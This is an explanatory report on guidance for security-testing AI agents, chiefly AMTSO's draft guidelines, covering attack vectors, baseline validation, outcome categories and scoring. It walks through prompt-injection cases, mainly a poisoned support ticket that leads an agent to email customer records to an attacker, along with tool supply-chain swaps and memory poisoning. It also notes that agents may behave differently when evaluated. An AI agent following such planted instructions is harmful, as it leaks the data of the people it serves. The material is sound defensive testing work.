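# Guidance for testing the security of AI agents: what it specifies and whether tests can be repeated

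## What a security test of an AI agent has to specify

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), plans and acts on behalf of a user or another system. It acts through tools, which are any capabilities the agent can call, such as database queries, file operations, browser actions and outgoing emails. A security test of an agent tries to determine, under controlled conditions, whether an attacker can turn those tools against the people who rely on them. Since 2025, testing associations, practitioner bodies, commercial laboratories and government agencies have published guidance on how to run such tests. A second tester can repeat a test only if its description specifies enough detail, so how much the guidance prescribes matters to anyone who wants to check a result or compare two.

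### How text becomes an action

A chatbot produces text that a person may act on, but an agent can take the next step without waiting for a person. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, wrote guidance on agentic AI with partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance lists the parts of an agentic system as the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. These parts work in a loop, which *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) breaks into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute and update the state. The loop runs until the agent meets the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Any text the agent retrieves goes into the model's context, the running text from which the model generates its next step.

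Suppose a company's customer support agent can read incoming tickets, look up customer records and send email. Without breaking into the company's network, an attacker opens a ticket that looks like an ordinary complaint but also contains text telling the agent to collect customer records and send them to an outside address. When an employee makes a reasonable request for a summary of the day's tickets, the agent reads the attacker's ticket, looks up the records and sends them to that address.

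Prompt injection is the manipulation of an agent through instructions placed in text it reads. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in retrieved content rather than in the user's message. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why such attacks are hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, an attacker puts a command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting the input as a command. An LLM has no equivalent boundary between data and commands, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", after a known class of flaw in which an attacker with few privileges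 gets a privileged component to act for him. The damage can be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated an attack very similar to the ticket example. They connected Cursor, an AI coding tool, to a Supabase database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking agents to outside tools and servers. The agent had elevated access to the database and also read messages from customers, so instructions in a support ticket could make it fetch private data and write them into a field that the attacker could see (Willison, 2025). Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that no customer had reported such a leak. It also says that Supabase's safeguards, including warnings wrapped around query results, had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. The demonstration is evidence that the attack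 works, but not that criminals had used it against Supabase's customers.

### Model, agent and security product

In the support example, a tester could examine the model alone, the whole agent, or a security product placed around the agent. To test the model alone, the tester gives it the ticket's text and checks whether the output follows the planted instructions. The model has no email tool in this test, so it can't send any email. If the tester instead runs the whole agent, with its tools, permissions, memory and agent host (the application or runtime in which the agent runs), they can check whether records reach the outside address. A security product might be a filter that inspects tool calls and blocks suspicious ones, and a buyer wants to know how much protection it adds.

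The attack may fail because the model declines to follow the ticket's instructions, because the host requires approval before email goes to an unknown address, or because the product blocks the call. A tester who knows only that the email was not sent cannot tell which of these happened. The *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) from AMTSO, an association of anti-malware testers and vendors, therefore distinguish a model's refusal from detection or prevention by the product.

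A good test result for a model does not show that an agent built on it is secure. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a model's text can score as harmless while the model silently changes a database query. A tester who reads only the agent's reply to an employee may see a summary of the day's tickets and miss that the agent also sent records out.

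### Benchmark, red teaming, penetration test and audit

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, often by software. For the support agent, a benchmark might consist of two hundred poisoned tickets and a check on whether any record leaves the system. Every agent faces the same tickets, which makes comparison easier, but the tickets do not change in response to what the agent does. Guidance on running benchmarks is still new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which said that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

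Red teaming means testing a system by playing the attacker, usually with freedom to adapt. If the first ticket fails, the red team studies the agent's reply and writes a better ticket. IAPS (2024), a policy institute, told NIST that practitioners were using the term for many distinct kinds of assurance technique. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, excludes red teaming from its scope but notes that testers can automate parts of it.

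In a penetration test, the tester has permission to break into a specific system and tries to show how far an attacker could get. The test normally produces a list of findings with evidence, and one working route from a ticket to stolen records is enough for a finding. When the target is an agent, penetration testing overlaps with red teaming. A law firm's account of its own assessments, published on Mondaq, describes red teaming that starts by settling test accounts, prohibited actions and stop conditions, as a penetration tester would, and then follows the path of a capable attacker.

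A compliance audit compares an organisation's policies, records and controls with a list of requirements. An auditor of the support agent might confirm that the company has a rule on outgoing email and keeps a log of approvals, without submitting a poisoned ticket. The audit can find a missing control, but it does not test whether existing controls stop an attack.

### Why ordinary penetration testing does not carry over

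Penetration testers can usually make three assumptions about conventional software that are less reliable for AI agents: the same request gets the same response, the software changes only when somebody installs an update, and a reset returns the system to a known state.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reports that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes when given the same task under identical conditions. Its data, from more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, measured reliability at ordinary tasks and not resistance to attackers. Security testers face the same variation, so an attack that fails once may work on the next attempt. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also advises testing agent hijacking attacks over multiple attempts.

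The model can also change without notice. Many leading models run on their developers' servers, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes them as closed, "versioned silently" and protected by changing safety layers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that providers may alter configurations in ways that are hard to detect from aggregate scores. If the poisoned ticket stops working in a retest, the company may have repaired its agent, or the provider may have changed the model the agent uses. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) says that fixed seeds and settings allow exact replay of a model run on local machines if the hardware and software stay the same, but it treats results on hosted models as measurements tied to a timestamp.

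A test also has to specify how it handles the agent's memory. The support agent may save part of the ticket in a long-term store and act on it a week later, in a conversation with a different employee. A test that ends with the first conversation would miss this. Data saved during one test run can also influence the next, in which case the tester is not repeating the same experiment.

The individual steps of an attack may all look harmless. Reading a ticket, looking up a record and sending an email are all part of a support agent's job, but they can cause harm depending on their sequence and where the email is sent. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn of multi-step attacks in which compromised behaviour in one component spreads through later steps. They also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so a good test result may be weak evidence of how an agent behaves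 in use.

### The seven things a methodology must fix

A test is repeatable if the same tester gets the same result when running it again, and reproducible if a different tester gets that result by following the published description. A laboratory can have a test that is repeatable on its own machines but that nobody else can reproduce, because the description omits the agent's permissions or the wording of the tickets. For agents, "the same result" will often have to mean a similar distribution of outcomes rather than an identical outcome each time.

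For a second tester to have a fair chance, a methodology must fix seven things:

1. The object tested, because the model, the whole agent and a security product can each produce a different result from the same attack.
2. The attack set, or the rule for sampling it, because a success rate only describes the attacks behind it.
3. The environment and versions, because a changed model, permission or starting memory can change the outcome.
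4. The attacker's knowledge and effort, because someone who can study the defence and try again has a better chance than someone who sends one fixed ticket.
5. The definition of success, because a suspicious reply and a stolen record are different events.
6. The number of runs and the treatment of variation, because a single run cannot tell a dependable defence from a lucky one.
7. The content of the report, because a second tester may have nothing else to work from.

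A text can specify a point without setting one value for every test, for example by giving a rule for choosing the number of runs. A text that leaves most of the seven points to the tester gives only principles. These can still improve a test, but two laboratories may follow them faithfully and run different tests.

The choice of attacks (point 2) matters most when comparing two test results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" of attack success rates or on measurements of low validity. For example, an agent that leaks on 5% of crude tickets is not necessarily safer than one that leaks on 20% of carefully written ones.

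*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists what to document about the test environment: model versions and settings, prompts, tool versions, permissions, initial memory and environment state, the arrangement of agents, and execution traces. It reviews 22 studies that had released at least one public artifact, such as code or test cases, and cautions that a release allows inspection but doesn't guarantee reproducibility. Some releases contain only selected prompts.

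A security test must also describe the attacker. A NIST (2025) taxonomy classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the support example, the attacker is what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call a malicious content provider, who controls some text the agent may read but need not be a user of the agent. The methodology must specify whether this person knows which model and security product the company uses, and how many tickets they may send. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations use a fixed attack strategy, and that defences typically look worse once the attacker can query the defended system and refine the attack.

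A test has to define what counts as success. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* asks evaluators to distinguish model influence, agent redirection and verified system impact. For the poisoned ticket, a plan that mentions exporting records might count as influence, a call to the email tool as redirection, and the arrival of the records at the outside address as impact. The same hundred runs could yield quite different success rates under these three definitions. The test also has to check that legitimate work can continue, since a product that blocks every email would stop the theft but make the support desk unusable. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* criticises most published evaluations for omitting false positives, and considers a defence impractical if it stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

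When a test runs each attack several times, the report must say whether it counts successful attempts or scenarios in which the attack worked at least once. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, defines as the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of attempts. Suppose a tester runs ten different poisoned tickets ten times each, and each ticket succeeds exactly once. The attack success rate is 10%, but the share of tickets that worked at least once is 100%.

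*DUMA-Bench* also uses a stricter measure of reliability, which estimates the chance that *k* independent trials of a task all succeed. If *c* of *n* trials succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}}^{\,k}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If the agent handles the ticket without leaking anything in 8 of 10 runs, the estimated chance that it does so is 80% for one trial, about 47% (56/120) for three in a row, and 22% for five in a row. A company that receives poisoned tickets every week should probably care more about the lower figures. The Princeton University researchers ran each task five times and recommend reporting the variance for each task along with the average. Five runs suited their study, but nothing suggests that five is right for every attack.

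A test report has to record even choices that might seem minor, because they can change the result. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) gives an example from ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Reruns of ASB are identical once the tester fixes the hash seed, a starting value that the software uses internally, so the test is repeatable by the ordinary standard. But some of the security verdicts change with the choice of seed, the fixed order of the tools, the order in which a judge receives the evidence, and the way the tester scores failed runs. A laboratory could therefore repeat its ASB result exactly even if that result depended partly on the seed it chose.

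## The AMTSO guidelines: scope, terms and attack vectors

The *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* tell laboratories how to test products that claim to protect AI agents. They come from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which formed in 2008 in response to problems with antivirus tests. In BetaNews' *Security companies forge an anti-malware standards organization* (2008), Righard Zwienenberg of the antivirus company Norman complained that most tests had a different winner and that testers usually did not describe their methods. According to Security Today's *Security Software Industry Takes Steps To Form Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization* (2008), AMTSO set out to publish objective standards and best practices, and opened its membership to academics, reviewers, testers and vendors.

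Companies that sell security products help write the guidance that laboratories use to test those products. AMTSO describes itself as a community of over 60 security and testing companies. Its members include vendors such as Microsoft, McAfee and Sophos, and laboratories such as AV-TEST and SE Labs, which have special status and rights as tester members. Critics in the security community have objected to the large number of vendors. NSS Labs, a testing company, brought an antitrust suit against AMTSO and three vendors, but a court later dismissed the case. In 2023, vendors and testers each held half the seats on AMTSO's board.

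AMTSO developed and adopted its agent guidelines within a few months. AMTSO (2026) reported the launch call of a new AI Security Working Group in its newsletter of 8 May 2026, and the group's draft, version 0.1, is dated 18 June. The next day, AMTSO (2026) announced that the group had worked "at speed" and invited comments from members and the public until 20 July. AMTSO (2026) also reported that some members were already running trial tests by early July. The organisation adopted and published the guidelines on 2 September. AMTSO's *Documents* web page gives this date but does not list any changes from the draft. The details below come from draft 0.1, and the adopted text may differ.

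The draft names 14 contributors. Six work for security vendors, seven work for companies that test security products, and one took part as an individual member. Half of the 14 come from two companies. Gen Digital has four, including one at its Avira brand, and the laboratory Artifact Security has three, including its founder, Stefan Dumitrascu, whom AMTSO (2026) had appointed president in February. None of the 14 works for a developer of leading AI models, although the working group had planned to approach AI experts outside AMTSO's membership.

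### What the guidelines cover

AMTSO defines an agentic security product as any product that claims to detect, prevent or reduce harm from attacks on agents, or that inspects or controls part of an agent's work, such as its prompts, tool calls or writes to memory. The product might be a separate program, a proxy between the agent and its tools, a browser component or a safeguard built into the agent platform.

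Products of such different designs should receive the same score if they protect the user equally well. In the support example from the previous section, one product might remove the attacker's instructions from the ticket before the agent reads it. Another might let the agent read them but block the email to the outside address, which would keep the customer records just as safe.

The working group also wants each test to reflect what the product claims to do. A product that does not process images, for example, should not lose points for failing to detect instructions in a screenshot. This is fair to the vendor, but it makes scores harder to compare, because a product with narrow claims is tested against fewer kinds of attack. A company whose agent reads screenshots needs to know the product's claimed scope as well as its score.

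The first version leaves out:

- a model's alignment, helpfulness, truthfulness or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules) as standalone properties;
- attacks on training or on the model itself, such as data poisoning, backdoors and model theft, where the test does not exercise any agent behaviour;
- conventional tests of malware, email, web or network protection, unless the control is part of a claim to protect agents;
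- attacks on the availability of AI infrastructure, such as flooding a service with traffic or exhausting its computing capacity;
- compliance audits of AI governance programmes.

Some of these exclusions depend on how the tester sets up the test. Examining a model for a hidden backdoor is out of scope, but the wording does not rule out a test in which the backdoor makes an agent misuse a tool. An ordinary email filter comes into scope if its vendor claims it protects agents from malicious instructions and the tester runs the agent as part of the test.

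The first version of the guidelines concentrates on scenarios in which the tester can observe and validate the agent's chain of actions. Doing so is easier with an agent that the laboratory has built than with a commercial assistant that shows only its final answer.

### Detection, prevention and model refusal

The draft's definitions determine whether the product or the AI model gets credit when an attack fails. Detection means that the product identifies a malicious or suspicious event and records or reports it. Prevention means that the product stops or meaningfully disrupts the malicious outcome, for instance by blocking a tool call, removing sensitive data or ending the session. Model refusal means that the AI model declines an unsafe instruction without any intervention by the product.

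Suppose a tester sends the support agent 100 poisoned tickets. The model refuses to follow 30 of them, the product blocks 50, and the remaining 20 lead to a leak. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 80% of the attacks failed, but under AMTSO's definitions the product prevented only 50%. The difference matters to a company that later switches to a cheaper model, which may refuse fewer of the tickets.

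A product can also cause a model to refuse. Supabase's warnings around query results, for example, work by influencing what the model does with the text. The working group allows a product credit for such a refusal only if the product "demonstrably caused" it. To show this, a tester would need to compare runs with and without the warnings, probably several of each because the model's responses vary.

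The definition of prevention is less clear when a person makes the final decision. The draft lists a request for user approval as an example of prevention, but if an employee approves the outgoing email without reading it, the records still leave the company. A tester has to decide whether the request alone counts or whether the email must be stopped. The definition's emphasis on stopping or disrupting the outcome favours the stricter reading.

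A false positive is legitimate activity or content that the product wrongly classifies as malicious. A false negative is a malicious "scenario, action or content item" that it misses. A product that overlooks the poisoned ticket but blocks the email therefore has a false negative if the tester counts content items, but not if the tester counts scenarios. The draft's general principles favour counting scenarios, because they credit effective protection at any relevant point in the chain.

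### The five attack vectors

An attack vector is the route by which malicious influence reaches the agent or harm leaves it. AMTSO lists five vectors in order of significance, without giving evidence for the order, and advises testers who cannot cover them all to focus on those listed first. A laboratory that followed this advice strictly and tested only the first vector would not include a poisoned ticket in its tests.

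The first vector is direct agent input, in which the attack comes through the channel that ordinary users use. The attacker may be a malicious user, an insider or someone with a stolen account, or may trick an honest user into submitting the text. For example, a customer chatting with the support agent might claim to be an administrator, ask which tools the agent has, and then ask for another customer's record. Each message may look harmless, so the tester should normally run and score the whole conversation. A product could intervene before the model processes a message, while the agent is planning, when the agent calls a tool or before the user sees the answer. The working group recommends caution in scoring the early questions about tools, because people with ordinary technical problems ask similar questions and a product may reasonably log them and wait.

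The second attack vector is the indirect content-mediated attack, such as the poisoned ticket. The malicious instruction could also be in a web page, a calendar invitation or a file in a code repository, sometimes as text that a human cannot see. A product could intervene at many points. It could inspect the ticket when the agent retrieves it, remove hidden text, or check the context the agent assembles for the model. Later it could check the plan, the tool call or the output, or ask the employee to confirm the email. An alert that comes only after the records have reached the outside address does not count as prevention.

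The third vector is the supply chain of tools, skills, extensions and MCP servers, where the attacker publishes, alters or impersonates something that gives the agent a new capability. For example, the company might connect its support agent to a translation tool that works properly for a month, until the publisher changes the tool's definition to also request the customer's full record. A malicious server can also offer a tool with the same name as a trusted one to get the agent to call the wrong one. A product could catch these attacks at tool registration, when a tool's definition becomes available to the agent. It could also check the server's identity, watch for changes in a tool's capabilities, or inspect the calls and network traffic that follow.

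A product may need a record of what the translation tool looked like a month ago to detect that it has changed. If the tester resets the product between the harmless and malicious phases, that record is lost and the test no longer measures this ability. The draft requires the report to state this. The working group also warns testers not to treat supply-chain attacks only as prompt injection, because they often exploit the trust that the agent or its owner has already placed in a tool.

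Outbound action and data exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider) come fourth. In these attacks the harm comes from something the agent does, such as sending records to an outside address, making a purchase, changing an account setting or running a command. A product can block or restrict the action even if it missed every earlier step, so the working group tells testers not to score only the first point of detection. It also tells them to set up a destination they control, so they can check whether the data arrived.

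The last vector covers memory, context and propagation between agents. Malicious instructions may remain in an agent's memory or a shared document until a later task activates them or a different agent reads them. For example, a billing agent with access to payment records might follow a note that the support agent saved from a poisoned ticket. AMTSO lists intervention points for direct and indirect attacks but not for this vector. However, its definition of a security product includes products that inspect memory writes and messages between agents. A product could therefore block the note when the support agent writes it, or block the billing agent's action later. The tester should confirm both the write and the later activation.

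These attacks are difficult to test consistently. The working group suggests that memory tests may be better suited to supplementary testing until it agrees on a common baseline. It limits tests across agents to simple scenarios in which two agents have defined permissions and communicate over a controlled channel.

### Why one attack can have two vectors

The five vectors describe different parts of an attack. Direct input, indirect content and the tool supply chain are ways of reaching the agent. Outbound action is where the harm occurs, but an attacker still needs some way to make the agent take that action. The memory vector describes how an attack lasts or spreads. The poisoned ticket attack therefore belongs to the indirect vector when the agent reads the ticket and to the outbound vector when the agent sends the records away.

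AMTSO acknowledges this overlap. The draft groups vectors both by how malicious influence reaches the agent and by where the harm occurs, and lets testers use them separately or together. An attack may begin under one vector and meet the product's defences at a different point.

This works well enough for designing attacks, since a realistic attack needs both a way in and a harmful result, but it causes trouble when laboratories report results by category. Suppose two laboratories send the same 100 poisoned tickets to the same agent, and the product prevents 80 leaks in each test. If one laboratory files the tickets under indirect content and the other under outbound action, the first will report an 80% prevention rate against indirect attacks and the second will report 80% against outbound actions. A buyer could easily conclude that the laboratories had tested different abilities.

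The overlap also makes it harder to follow the advice to focus on the vectors listed first. A tester who drops the fourth vector still has to watch for outgoing emails, because otherwise the poisoned ticket would have no harmful outcome to measure. The order is more useful for choosing how attacks should enter than which harms to look for.

### Six ways to classify a test case

Testers should classify each test case by at least six dimensions, including the attack vector. The table applies them to the poisoned ticket.

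| Dimension | Categories in the draft | The poisoned ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Any of the five vectors described above | Indirect content and outbound action |
| Target of protection | The agent's host, tool calls or data sources; a browser session or local file system; a user or consumer account; an enterprise application or external service | Data source |
| Environment type | Consumer; small business; enterprise; developer; browser-based; endpoint-based; cloud-based; mixed | Enterprise, and perhaps also cloud-based |
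| Harm type | Data exposure; credential exposure; unauthorised action; persistence; lateral movement; social engineering amplification; fraud enablement; malware delivery; policy bypass | Data exposure |
| Severity | Low; medium; high; critical | Depends on the tester's criteria |
| Required capability | Retrieval; memory; database, file, network, shell, identity or messaging access; payment or transaction capability; no tool use | Retrieval, database access and messaging access |

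The other dimensions reduce the problem of overlapping vectors. If both laboratories record data exposure as the harm type, a reader can see that their tests had the same result even though they chose different vectors. The laboratories could avoid the confusion altogether by using the vector only to record how the attack enters and the harm type to record its result, but the draft does not require this.

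Severity is the hardest dimension to compare because each tester sets its own criteria. Testers have to disclose these criteria, but a leak of 50 customer records could still be "high" in one report and "medium" in another.

AMTSO also does not provide a standard set of test cases or specify how many there should be for each vector. It tells testers to choose cases according to the product's claims and realistic harm to users, and to avoid a collection that suits only one vendor's architecture, one model, one agent host or one type of prompt injection. It leaves for future work the question of whether it can safely publish standard attacks and data sets. A second tester could use the classification to label cases in the same way as the first, but would need the first tester's cases to repeat the test.

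The source of those cases can also affect the result. Testers may write their own, take them from public research or accept them from vendors whose products are in the test. A vendor has an interest in supplying attacks that its own product already stops, so the draft tells testers to avoid giving disproportionate weight to cases from any single vendor, and to report the distribution where feasible. It sets no maximum share for one vendor or for all vendors combined. Five vendors could therefore supply all the cases in a test, a fifth each, without any one of them dominating it.

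## The AMTSO guidelines: valid attacks, scoring and reports

AMTSO's working group would like every test to use realistic agents, tools, data and user workflows in an environment the tester fully controls. It expects testers will often have to compromise, and asks them to disclose any compromise that could affect how readers interpret the results.

### Setting up the environment

To test a product that protects the support agent, a laboratory might invent a company with a thousand customers and set up its own "outside" email address. The draft allows only synthetic or approved data, which rules out real customer records, credentials, payment cards and live user accounts. Services that look external should run on infrastructure that the tester controls or has isolated from the public. If the laboratory puts a unique marker in each invented record, it can search the mail that arrives at the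 outside address for those markers and count the records that leaked.

The tester should document at least:

- the agent host, the agent framework and their versions;
- the LLM's provider, name and, where available, version, with its sampling settings, its safety settings and the handling of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model);
- the security product's version, deployment mode, configuration, policy settings and position in the system;
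- the agent's tools, permissions, data sources and external endpoints;
- the test data, including which fields count as sensitive;
- network isolation, logging, reset procedures and the controls of the test harness (the software that runs and records the test);
- known differences from a real deployment.

A second tester could rebuild much of the test from these details. The model is the hardest part to reproduce, because testers have to report its version only if the provider makes one available. They can also describe how the agent handles its system prompt without publishing the wording, even though different wording could change whether an attack works.

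A laboratory may also build its own agent for the test, but it should copy the intended setting closely. A coding agent, for example, needs repository files, build scripts and placeholder secrets, while a browser agent needs realistic pages, forms and login sessions. The laboratory should report which behaviours were real, which it simulated, and which tools only returned canned responses.

### Which attacks count

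Before switching on the security product, the tester checks that each scenario works, a step AMTSO calls baseline validation. A harmless task, such as summarising ordinary tickets, should succeed, and an attack should reach its unsafe outcome.

Under the draft's validity rule, a test case normally counts only if the malicious outcome can occur in the same environment when the product is absent, disabled or set not to intervene. If a poisoned ticket can't make the unprotected agent leak anything, the product has nothing to stop, so the tester should not record a miss. The ticket may still be useful as a harmless control. The draft makes an exception for tests that deliberately measure how a product behaves alongside a model that refuses.

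The rule keeps a laboratory from padding a test with crude attacks that would fail against any current model. But it also makes the set of valid attacks depend on the model. Suppose two laboratories start with the same 50 poisoned tickets. One uses an older model, on which 40 of the tickets work. The other uses a newer model, on which only 15 work, and these may well be the most skilfully written. The two laboratories would score the same product on different attacks, although both had followed the rule.

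The rule requires only that the malicious outcome "can occur" and sets no minimum success rate. A ticket might work in one of ten baseline runs and then fail in all ten runs with the product switched on. This would be weak evidence that the product works, because if the ticket's true success rate is 10%, it would also fail in all ten runs against an unprotected agent about 35% of the time.

The result of baseline validation can also depend on whether the tester removes the product or sets it not to intervene. A product that wraps database results in warnings might still do so in monitoring mode, and the warnings might make the model refuse. The attack would then fail baseline validation and be excluded from the test, even though the product had stopped it. Removing the product avoids this problem, but a tester may not be able to remove a safeguard that is part of the agent platform.

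A scenario can also stop working during the test. The outside address may become unreachable, a tool may no longer register, or an update to the model may stop the attack before the product needs to act. The working group compares such scenarios to malware samples that have become inactive. A scenario remains active if it still causes its harm, or if the test harness can safely imitate the attacker's infrastructure and verify the unsafe outcome. If the attacker's server has disappeared, for example, the laboratory can replace it with its own.

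AMTSO therefore recommends checking scenarios before and after the protected runs where feasible. Suppose the provider updates the model on Wednesday and the tickets stop working. A laboratory that checked them only on Monday might credit the product for Thursday's failed attacks. The report should note any such change, but the draft does not specify whether to discard the runs between the two checks.

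### Resetting and repeating the runs

Before each run of an independent scenario, the tester should normally reset the conversation, short-term memory, local files, test database, external endpoints and tool servers. To test memory poisoning or a tool that changes over time, the tester has to preserve some of these and should describe what they kept.

The working group recognises that cached tool results, earlier user approvals and anything the product has learned can also affect a test, but it leaves them out of its list of things to reset. Their effect could be large. An employee who clicks "always allow" in the first run may not see another approval prompt in the next nine. A product that learns from the first poisoned ticket may detect the others more easily. Two laboratories could each run the same ticket ten times and get different results because only one reinstalled the product between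 runs.

When the model's variability materially affects the result, testers should repeat the runs and report the distribution of outcomes instead of a single pass or fail. The tester's methodology sets the number of repetitions, which may vary with the complexity of the scenario. A tester has to repeat at least some runs to find out whether the variability matters.

Testers should also explain and justify their policy on variability. Where possible, they should report statistics on the confidence, consistency and error margin of the results, and describe anything outside their control, such as live web pages the agent read during the test.

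### Six outcomes

The tester classifies the result of each run as one of six outcomes. The examples in the table use the poisoned ticket.

| Outcome | Definition in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The product stopped or materially disrupted the malicious outcome | The product blocks the email to the outside address |
| Detected but not prevented | The product recognised the attack, but did not stop the harm | The product raises an alert, but the records leave |
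| Model refusal | The model refused without demonstrable intervention by the product | The model declines to look up the records |
| Model recognition | The model mentioned that something looked suspicious, but the product took no action and nothing blocked the harm | The agent remarks on the odd text in the ticket and sends the records anyway |
| Missed or successful attack | The malicious action completed without relevant detection or prevention by the product | The records leave without any alert |
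| Inconclusive | The tester cannot determine the outcome | The product's log reports a blocked email, but the email arrived |

An outcome may be inconclusive because of the model's variability, a failure in the environment, too little instrumentation or contradictory evidence. Testers should prefer observable evidence to the vendor's assertions. Such evidence includes product logs, records of tool calls, network captures and warnings shown to the user.

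Some products report only the total number of detections. The tester may then have to rely on checking whether the records reached the outside address, and should state this limitation.

Some runs do not fit any of the six outcomes well. The model may overlook the attacker's instructions and summarise the ticket without refusing. The product may also raise an alert about a ticket that the model then refuses, and the draft has no outcome for a correct detection when the model prevented the harm.

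Model recognition also overlaps with missed attacks, because in both cases the records leak and the product does nothing. If a laboratory moved 20 runs from "missed" to "model recognition", it would report 20 fewer misses for the same number of leaks.

### One set of results, three scores

In an invented example, a laboratory starts with 50 poisoned tickets, and 10 of them fail baseline validation. It runs each of the other 40 ten times with the product switched on, which makes 400 runs. The product prevents the leak in 220 runs and detects the attack without preventing it in 40. The model refuses in 80 runs, the product misses the attack in 50, and 10 runs are inconclusive. No run ends in model recognition.

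The laboratory could use these results to calculate three different protection rates:

| Calculation | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented runs as a share of all runs | 220 of 400 | 55% |
| Prevented runs as a share of runs that were neither refusals nor inconclusive | 220 of 310 | 71% |
| Prevented runs and model refusals as a share of all runs | 300 of 400 | 75% |

The draft rules out 75% as a score for the product, because that figure credits the product with the model's refusals. It does not specify whether the score should be 55% or 71%. It requires testers to report detection and prevention results for each category of attack, but does not specify the denominator. In July, AMTSO (2026) announced that the working group would review comments before formal adoption, so the adopted version may specify one.

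Dividing by all runs, which seems the more cautious choice, can penalise a product for acting late. Suppose one product removes the attacker's instructions from every ticket before the model reads it, and another blocks every email that would leak records. The model refuses a fifth of the tickets that reach it. The first product scores 100%. The second scores only 80%, because in the other runs the model refuses before the agent tries to send an email. The customer records are equally safe with both products, so these scores would conflict with AMTSO's principle that a product's design should not affect its score.

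If the laboratory leaves out refusals, both products score 100%, so the 71% calculation is better for comparing products. A company that already uses the same model might care more about how often records leave, which happens in 90 of the 400 runs (22.5%) in the invented example. Readers could calculate all these figures if the laboratory published the number of runs with each outcome.

The validity rule also affects the score. Suppose the laboratory had kept the 10 failed tickets and run each one ten times, with no leak and no action by the product. It could have counted the extra 100 runs as misses and reported 44% (220 of 500), or counted them as failed attacks and reported 80% (400 of 500).

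All 40 remaining tickets worked at least once without the product, yet the model refused 80 times with it. The model may refuse some of the time anyway, but the product may also have caused some of the refusals, in which case it deserves credit for them. The laboratory could check by also running each ticket ten times without the product. About 80 refusals in those runs would suggest that the product had little effect, while 10 would suggest that it had caused many of the original 80.

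An average can also hide differences between tickets. A product that stops 22 tickets every time and the other 18 never would score 55%, and so would one that stops each ticket about 55% of the time. The vendor would have a specific weakness to fix in the first product, while the second would be generally unreliable.

The error margin depends on this pattern. If all 400 runs were independent, the 95% margin would be about 5 percentage points either way. If the ten runs of each ticket always had the same result, the laboratory would in effect have only 40 observations, and the margin would be about 15 points. The draft asks for an error margin without explaining how to calculate it.

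### Protection at any point in the chain

A product gets credit wherever it intervenes, as long as it prevents the malicious outcome or meaningfully protects the user. The draft counts an attack as prevented if the product "materially disrupted" the outcome, but does not specify how much disruption is enough. It is therefore unclear how to score a product that redacts 45 of 50 customer records and lets the other five through. Testers can reduce this ambiguity by defining the unsafe outcome in advance. For direct prompt injection, AMTSO recommends that testers state for each scenario what the user legitimately wants, what the attacker tells the agent to do, which tools the agent has, what would count as harm and where the product could reasonably intervene.

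Testers may also examine one stage of an attack on its own, such as by checking whether the product recognises a poisoned ticket when the agent retrieves it. A product that acts only on the outgoing email would fail this check even if it always prevented the leak. The working group therefore wants a test of a whole product to balance single-stage tests with complete attacks, and the methodology to state which kind each result comes from.

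### False positives, delay and approval prompts

The tester also has to give the agent legitimate work, to check whether the product blocks too much. The draft recommends tasks that resemble attacks but are authorised. Examples include an analyst's database queries, a bulk export to an approved internal destination, a developer's request to scan code for exposed credentials, and a summary of a harmless web page about security.

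Testers should report false positives separately from attack results and, where useful, break them down by type of work and severity of impact. If the product in the invented example also blocked 30 of 200 legitimate requests, its false-positive rate would be 15%, whichever protection rate the laboratory chose. The draft does not set a minimum number of legitimate tasks or an acceptable false-positive rate.

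Products can also slow down the agent. AMTSO suggests that detailed performance testing may be outside the scope of the first version, but it advises testers to measure delay separately for different operations, because a user may tolerate a longer wait when adding a new tool than when sending a chat message. Testers can compare the same task with the product disabled, in monitoring mode, and with blocking or approval prompts switched on. If a summary takes 20 seconds without the product, 22 seconds in monitoring mode and 40 seconds with approval prompts, most of the added delay comes from waiting for the employee to respond.

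The working group wants testers to treat approval prompts as more than a source of delay. Test reports should distinguish automatic blocking from users' decisions, and describe whether a prompt gives a reasonable person enough information to decide. A prompt that names the outside address and lists the customer records would help an employee more than one that asks only whether the agent may continue.

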